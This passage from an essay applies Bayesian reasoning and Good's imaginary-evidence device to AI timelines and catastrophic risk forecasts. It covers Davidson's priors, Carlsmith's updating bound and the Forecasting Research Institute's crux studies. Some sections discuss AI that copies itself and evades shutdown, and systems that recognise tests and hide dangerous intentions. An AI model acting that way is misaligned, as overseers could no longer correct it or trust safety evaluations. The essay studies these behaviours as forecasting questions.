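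Ten months later, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin found the result impressive but didn't change his timelines, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics. Training is easy there, since a computer can check the answers. Even if a problem is famous, the Bayes factor of solving it is close to 1 for a person who expects AI to solve it whether or not AI is about to transform the world.

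Wiblin's own imagined evidence was more mundane. He said that if businesses run by AI models became profitable and competed successfully with human managers, he would see it as a big sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. The company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. By July 2026 the café's AI manager had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them, and the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

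Suppose a person would give even odds that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2030 if they saw the shops succeed, and thinks the shops are four times as likely to succeed if this claim is true as if it is false. Their prior odds are then 1/4, a probability of 20%. But a shop might also make money because customers come when an AI runs it, or because the human staff quietly correct its mistakes. Ten ordinary shops that stay profitable for two years would be better evidence than one famous café, although 2030 would be much closer by the time anyone had the results.

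### Imaginary years

Imagining a long run of failures leads to another form of the device, in which a person expresses a prior as a number of imaginary observations, like the imaginary voters in the polling example. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) traces the idea to Good's 1950 book and shows that it is exact for a large family of standard statistical models. A doctor who expects about 10% of patients to improve on a placebo, and is as confident as if she had watched ten of them, can write her prior as one imagined improvement and nine imagined failures.

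To apply this to AI, treat each year of research as a trial that either produces the technology or fails. Start with one imagined success and *b* imagined failures. After *n* real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is the share of successes among all the trials, real and imagined, once the two kinds are pooled:

chance next year = 1 ÷ (1 + b + n)

Someone who imagines that a hundred years of research have failed, and gives the next year a 0.5% (1 in 200) chance of success, must have b = 99. This implies that they gave the first year a chance of 1 in 100.

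For a longer period, multiply the chances of failing in each year. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is

k ÷ (b + n + k)

AI research began as a field in 1956, so it was about 70 years old by 2026. With b = 99, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/179, about 5.6%. With b = 299, it is 10/379, about 2.6%. The imagined failures have such a large effect because the real data contain no successes. In a simulated drug trial with 300 patients, by contrast, Polson and Sokolov found that adding ten imaginary patients at each of two doses narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 3% to 6%.

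One answer is enough to find b only if the person accepts exactly one imagined success. With v imagined successes and a first-year chance of 1/N, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (N + n/v), and the person has to answer a second question. If they say 0.5% after 100 failed years and 0.33% after 200, then v is 1 and the first-year chance is 1 in 100, as before. If they say 0.5% and then 0.45%, v is about 4.5 and the first-year chance is only about 1 in 178. The method is weak here because few people have a clear feeling for the difference between 0.33% and 0.45%.

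### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes the fullest use of imaginary years for AI. Davidson sought to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, and defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956 and receiving a yearly report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

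Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional starting point, assumes one imagined success and one imagined failure. It gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036, counting from 2020. Davidson rejected it because it also gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, centered on 1 in 300. He based this range on loose comparisons, including with eleven ambitious scientific and technological projects that took a median of 75 years.

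Davidson chose the number of imagined successes by a method very close to the one Good recommended, though he did not present it as Good's device. He imagined giving AGI a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in the first year of work, then learning that 50 years of work had failed, and later another 50. With a tenth of an imagined success, the chance drops to 1 in 600 after the first 50 years. He thought this drop far too large, because 50 failures would not be very surprising. With ten imagined successes, the chance is still 1 in 110 after a century, which he thought too small a change. With one imagined success, it is 1 in 150 after 50 years and 1 in 200 after 100, which he found the most reasonable.

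People have tried to automate their work for millennia, so the years before 1956 could also count as failures to build AGI. If every year since 5000 BC counts equally, AGI has only about a 0.2% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson replied that ancient years should count for less because technology advanced so slowly then. When he weighted each year by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as about 220 modern years, and his central estimate fell only from 4.2% to 2.7%.

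He also questioned whether a trial should be a year at all. If research effort or computing power drives progress, a year in which they grow quickly ought to count as several trials. His estimates for AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research effort to date | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

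The estimates get higher further down the table because research effort was growing faster in AI than in most fields, and computing power was growing even faster. After weighting the approaches and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the framework useless because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had partly answered this objection by comparing his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two approaches gave chances within a factor of 2 of each other.

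A more serious objection is that the method leaves out visible progress. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission was making them too low. When the method counts calendar years, each year without AGI is one more failure, however much AI improves that year. His central assumptions gave a 4.2% probability of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036. After six more failures, they give 2.6% for the remaining ten.

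### Timelines in 2026

Forecasters who do take progress into account mostly shortened their timelines in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the project's timelines had become slightly shorter again.

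Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, mainly because AI had completed software projects that would take people months or years. The change implies a Bayes factor of about 2.4, not much more than Christiano had assigned to the olympiad medal. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had lowered the estimate for full automation before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that its author had thought quite plausible.

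Wiblin's own timelines shortened by about a year. He thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028 but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a broad range of dates and thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. Anthropic gave earlier dates, saying in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubted this prediction.

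These forecasts are about different things, and the world may take a long time to change after the technology exists. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will take less than three years to spread through the economy and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Someone could therefore expect automated research in 2028 and an economic transformation in the late 2030s without contradicting themselves.

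Good's arithmetic can connect these forecasts to the imaginary years. Suppose someone starts from the 2.6% but, after seeing what AI can do, gives even odds on AGI by 2036. Their prior odds are 10/369, so they must think the progress so far is about 37 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Even if they think this progress was certain given AGI by 2036, they must give it less than a 3% chance otherwise.

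People who think that skill at coding and mathematics will soon extend to everything else may find that reasonable. Wiblin's doubts about messy real-world work point to a smaller factor, because AI could be excellent at tasks with checkable answers and still be a long way from running a café. With a factor of 5, the probability of AGI by 2036 is only 12%. A person who finds that too low can also question the starting point. Starting from Davidson's 15% for computing power, a factor of about 6 gives even odds. However, that estimate dates from before the last six years of failure, and the growth in computing power is itself part of the progress they would be counting.

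## Catastrophic risk: how worried would you be after seeing it?

Asking people directly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe gives unstable answers. The Forecasting Research Institute encountered this problem after its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

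The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Its research director described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The public's median was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. The estimate for AI had dropped by a factor of 600,000, or 58 db, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. That drop is almost as large as the weight of evidence from six correct digits in Good's ESP example.

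In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left, so they may only have meant "very unlikely". Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One blamed a switch from percentages to odds of "1 in x", because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another thought the tiny probabilities in the examples mattered more. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller for experts and superforecasters. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on either group.

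### Carlsmith's 5%

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found a fault in his own direct answer by imagining what he would later see. In 2021 he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) at 5% by 2070. He had also given a 65% chance that people would develop the kind of advanced, goal-directed systems that could cause one. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he put the two figures together. If nearly all the risk comes from such systems, the probability of catastrophe once they exist is

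0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 7.7%

Carlsmith imagined facing a machine that surpasses humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and then billions of such machines. He expected to be "more than 8% scared". He concluded that his 5% estimate of the risk was too low and soon raised it to over 10%. If he still gave such systems a 65% chance of existing, he would put the risk above 15% once they existed.

This is close to Good's device, though Carlsmith does not present it that way. He needed only the total-probability check, which requires a probability for the imagined evidence and a guess at his reaction to it, and he did not use a Bayes factor. His original figures imply a Bayes factor of about 1.6 for the arrival of advanced systems, if catastrophe is impossible without them, but few people would know how to judge that number directly.

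Another of his examples uses GPT-6, in 2023 a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their probability today should be

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 42%

From a distance, though, the same person might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their probability only to 20%. They then arrive at 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 18%. If the model comes out and they jump to 50% after all, they have contradicted themselves. Carlsmith shows how this could cost them money. Believing that they will be at 20%, they agree to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom, if GPT-6 turns out scary. When it does, they value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. (He sets aside the difficulty of collecting.)

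If someone's probability of catastrophe really is 18%, and they are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be scary, they cannot coherently go above 22.5% (0.18 ÷ 0.80) after seeing that it is. Evidence that a person strongly expects can't raise their probability much, however dramatic it is.

### How much more worried can a person expect to become?

Carlsmith generalises this into a bound: nobody should think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability will ever rise *x*-fold. Let *p* be the present probability and *q* the chance that it ever reaches *x* times *p*. Suppose we record the probability when it first reaches that level, or at the end if it never does. The average recorded probability, weighted by the chance of each future, must equal *p*. The futures in which the probability reaches that level contribute at least *q* × *xp* to the average, and the others cannot contribute less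 than zero, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*.

A person who puts the probability of doom at 1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith applies this bound to the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million. If someone with that figure would move to 1% after seeing an impressive new model, they must have thought the chance of such a model appearing was less than 1 in 50,000, so they can't also say it was on trend. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

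The bound also applies to more ordinary evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI doom below 1 in 1,000 because no leading journal has published the argument for it. If they think there is a 10% chance that one will, and would then raise their probability above 1%, it should already be above 1 in 1,000.

However, a person can coherently expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their probability of dying is 8%. They should be 80% confident that they will reach the one-mile point, see no sign, and raise that probability to 10%. The missing sign wouldn't justify raising it to 50%.

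Carlsmith warns against taking such constraints too seriously when the original number meant little. He imagines someone pressed to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say 1 in 10⁵⁰, then change it to 1 in 10⁴⁰ a moment later. Under the bound, this should almost never happen, but they had no real belief at that level of precision. The same may be true of the survey respondents who dropped from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Carlsmith's 2021 figures implied at most a 50% chance that his own estimate would later double, as it did. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but is also content to say that he was just wrong.

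An imagined reaction might also reflect fear rather than evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate at home for that reason. Carlsmith concedes that deciding when to trust a future reaction is "a judgment call". He trusts his future self partly because that person will have far more data. He also thinks people can know a fact without taking it in, as when a journalist has an accurate casualty count but doesn't grasp what a casualty is the way a soldier does. He would defer to his future self just as readily if that self were less afraid.

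His first reason is better than his second. New data can justify changing a probability, but picturing known facts more vividly can justify it only if the person had been neglecting them. The experiments with coloured balls suggest that people do neglect imagined evidence, so Carlsmith has some reason to distrust the estimate he made calmly and from a distance. But the phobic passenger can check the fear against how often planes crash, and no comparable record exists for superintelligent machines. The reaction can also be too weak. Carlsmith notes that feats which once sounded alarming, such as an AI winning the mathematics olympiad, can seem mundane when they happen and the observer still has ordinary problems such as back pain.

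### Twenty-two forecasters look for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of the argument about AI risk which future evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

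They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the rapidly growing response of governments and the public to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

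Carlsmith's question also applies to the sceptics, whose median probability was 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. For a person who holds both medians, the probability of catastrophe given such AI is at most 0.12% ÷ 0.90, which is about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. That is very low for someone imagining such machines. The 2100 deadline partly explains it. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of disasters that included mass death and misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

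The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes and collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the most promising was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues give the forecasts of one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Of all 121 such pairs, theirs had the median expected change in disagreement.

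| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Both sets of forecasts pass the total-probability check, but they could hardly have failed it, because the researchers asked only for the probability of catastrophe if the finding occurs and calculated the probability if it does not. Asking forecasters for both probabilities would have tested whether their forecasts were coherent.

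The implied Bayes factors are very small. The finding would multiply Yael's odds on catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1, or 1.7 db and 0.4 db respectively. A single six with Good's suspect die gives 3 db of evidence.

Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the pair's disagreement by 1.2 points out of 22.7, using a compromise forecast of 22% for the finding. Recalculating from the forecasts in the table gives about 1.0. The result depends on whose forecast for the finding one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because no one can expect evidence to raise or lower their own probability on average, and Blake's barely changes. With Blake's 15%, the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points, because Blake thinks METR probably won't report the abilities, which would lower Yael's probability of catastrophe. If METR does report them, the two will disagree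 by more than they did at the start.

Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some of the concerned group thought it would show that powerful AI was coming sooner. Others thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only "barely" have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought that one criterion was much harder than the rest for a frontier model built to run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. Sceptics and the concerned group may therefore have been imagining quite different events when they gave their forecasts.

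The concerned group gave conflicting answers about "escalating warning shots", two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Such incidents raised the group's median from 23% to 37% in forecasts that took about ten minutes, but lowered it from 23% to 17% in forecasts that took about an hour, on a version of the same question. Either direction is defensible, because a disaster can show that AI is dangerous and also frighten governments into controlling it. But someone who can't say which effect is larger has no Bayes factor to put into Good's formula.

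### What would take a sceptic to 2%?

A hypothetical forecaster starts at the sceptics' 0.12% and wonders what would bring them to 2%. Their odds would have to go from about 1 in 832 to 1 in 49, which takes a Bayes factor of 17, or 12 db. By Carlsmith's bound, they can give at most a 6% chance to ever reaching 2%. To be this strong, evidence that always appears before a catastrophe must appear in no more than 1 in 17 of the futures without one. If it appears before only half of catastrophes, the limit is 1 in 34.

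Impressive AI alone can't meet this standard. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will surpass humans at most cognitive work this century must expect it in nearly all the good futures too, so its arrival has a Bayes factor of at most 1.1. The same goes for many milestones on the way. On a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems, the median sceptic would have put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant would have put the risk slightly lower if it happened. An AI has since disproved a conjecture about unit distances, and by these forecasts such a result should hardly worry anyone more.

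Bad behaviour by AI is more promising evidence, because it should be rarer in safe futures. If METR reported that models could replicate and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a factor of 10. Two escalating AI disasters would raise it to 1.3%, a factor of 13. Applying these factors to the invented forecaster's probability gives about 1.2% and 1.6%, so even two disasters in which AI killed large numbers of people would not be enough.

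Multiplying the factors for the two events would take the forecaster to almost 14%. That is probably too high, because an AI that can kill on that scale may well have the abilities METR is looking for, in which case the second event adds much less than the first. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several events at once. In a related project called Conditional Trees, the Forecasting Research Institute uses forecasts from AI experts to build a branching set of conditional probabilities, chosen to be as informative as possible about AI risk. Such a tree can show what the second event adds once the first has happened.

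Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached at least 5% by 2030. This is sensible, since a shift among careful people suggests they have seen something important. But the shift wouldn't show what that is, and if every superforecaster waits for the others to move first, no one's estimate will change.

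### Systems that look safe either way

Reassuring evidence has a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A safe system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. A dangerous system would pass it 10% of the time if it behaves in the test as it would anywhere else, but 90% of the time if it can recognise the test and hide its intentions. After a pass, the probability of danger falls to 2.6% in the first case, but only to 19% in the second. Ten passes may be little more reassuring than one, because a system that can hide its intentions in the first test can probably hide them in the rest.

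Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and grants that things may look fairly fine right up to a disaster. But he objects to people who treat every alarming result as confirmation and every reassuring one as meaningless. He recalls someone saying in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That position fails the total-probability check. In the deceptive-system example, failing the test would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 33%, so passing has to lower it, if only by a point. Yael's forecasts follow this rule, falling from 22.9% to 19.4% if METR finds nothing by the end of 2030.

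Optimists and pessimists may also make much the same predictions about the coming years. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought an AI would first win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, and superforecasters thought 2035. An AI did so in 2025, which surprised both groups and gave neither much evidence against the other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this may be a general difficulty, because an exponential curve looks much like a flat line at first.

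*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that policymakers stop relying on a single probability of doom and ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and that it won't. Someone might decide, for example, that the evidence gives 5% support to catastrophe and 60% to safety, and leave 35% uncommitted. Their probability of catastrophe then lies between 5% and 40%, much like the upper and lower values that Good allowed. A test that a dangerous system would pass as easily as a safe one does not narrow that range.
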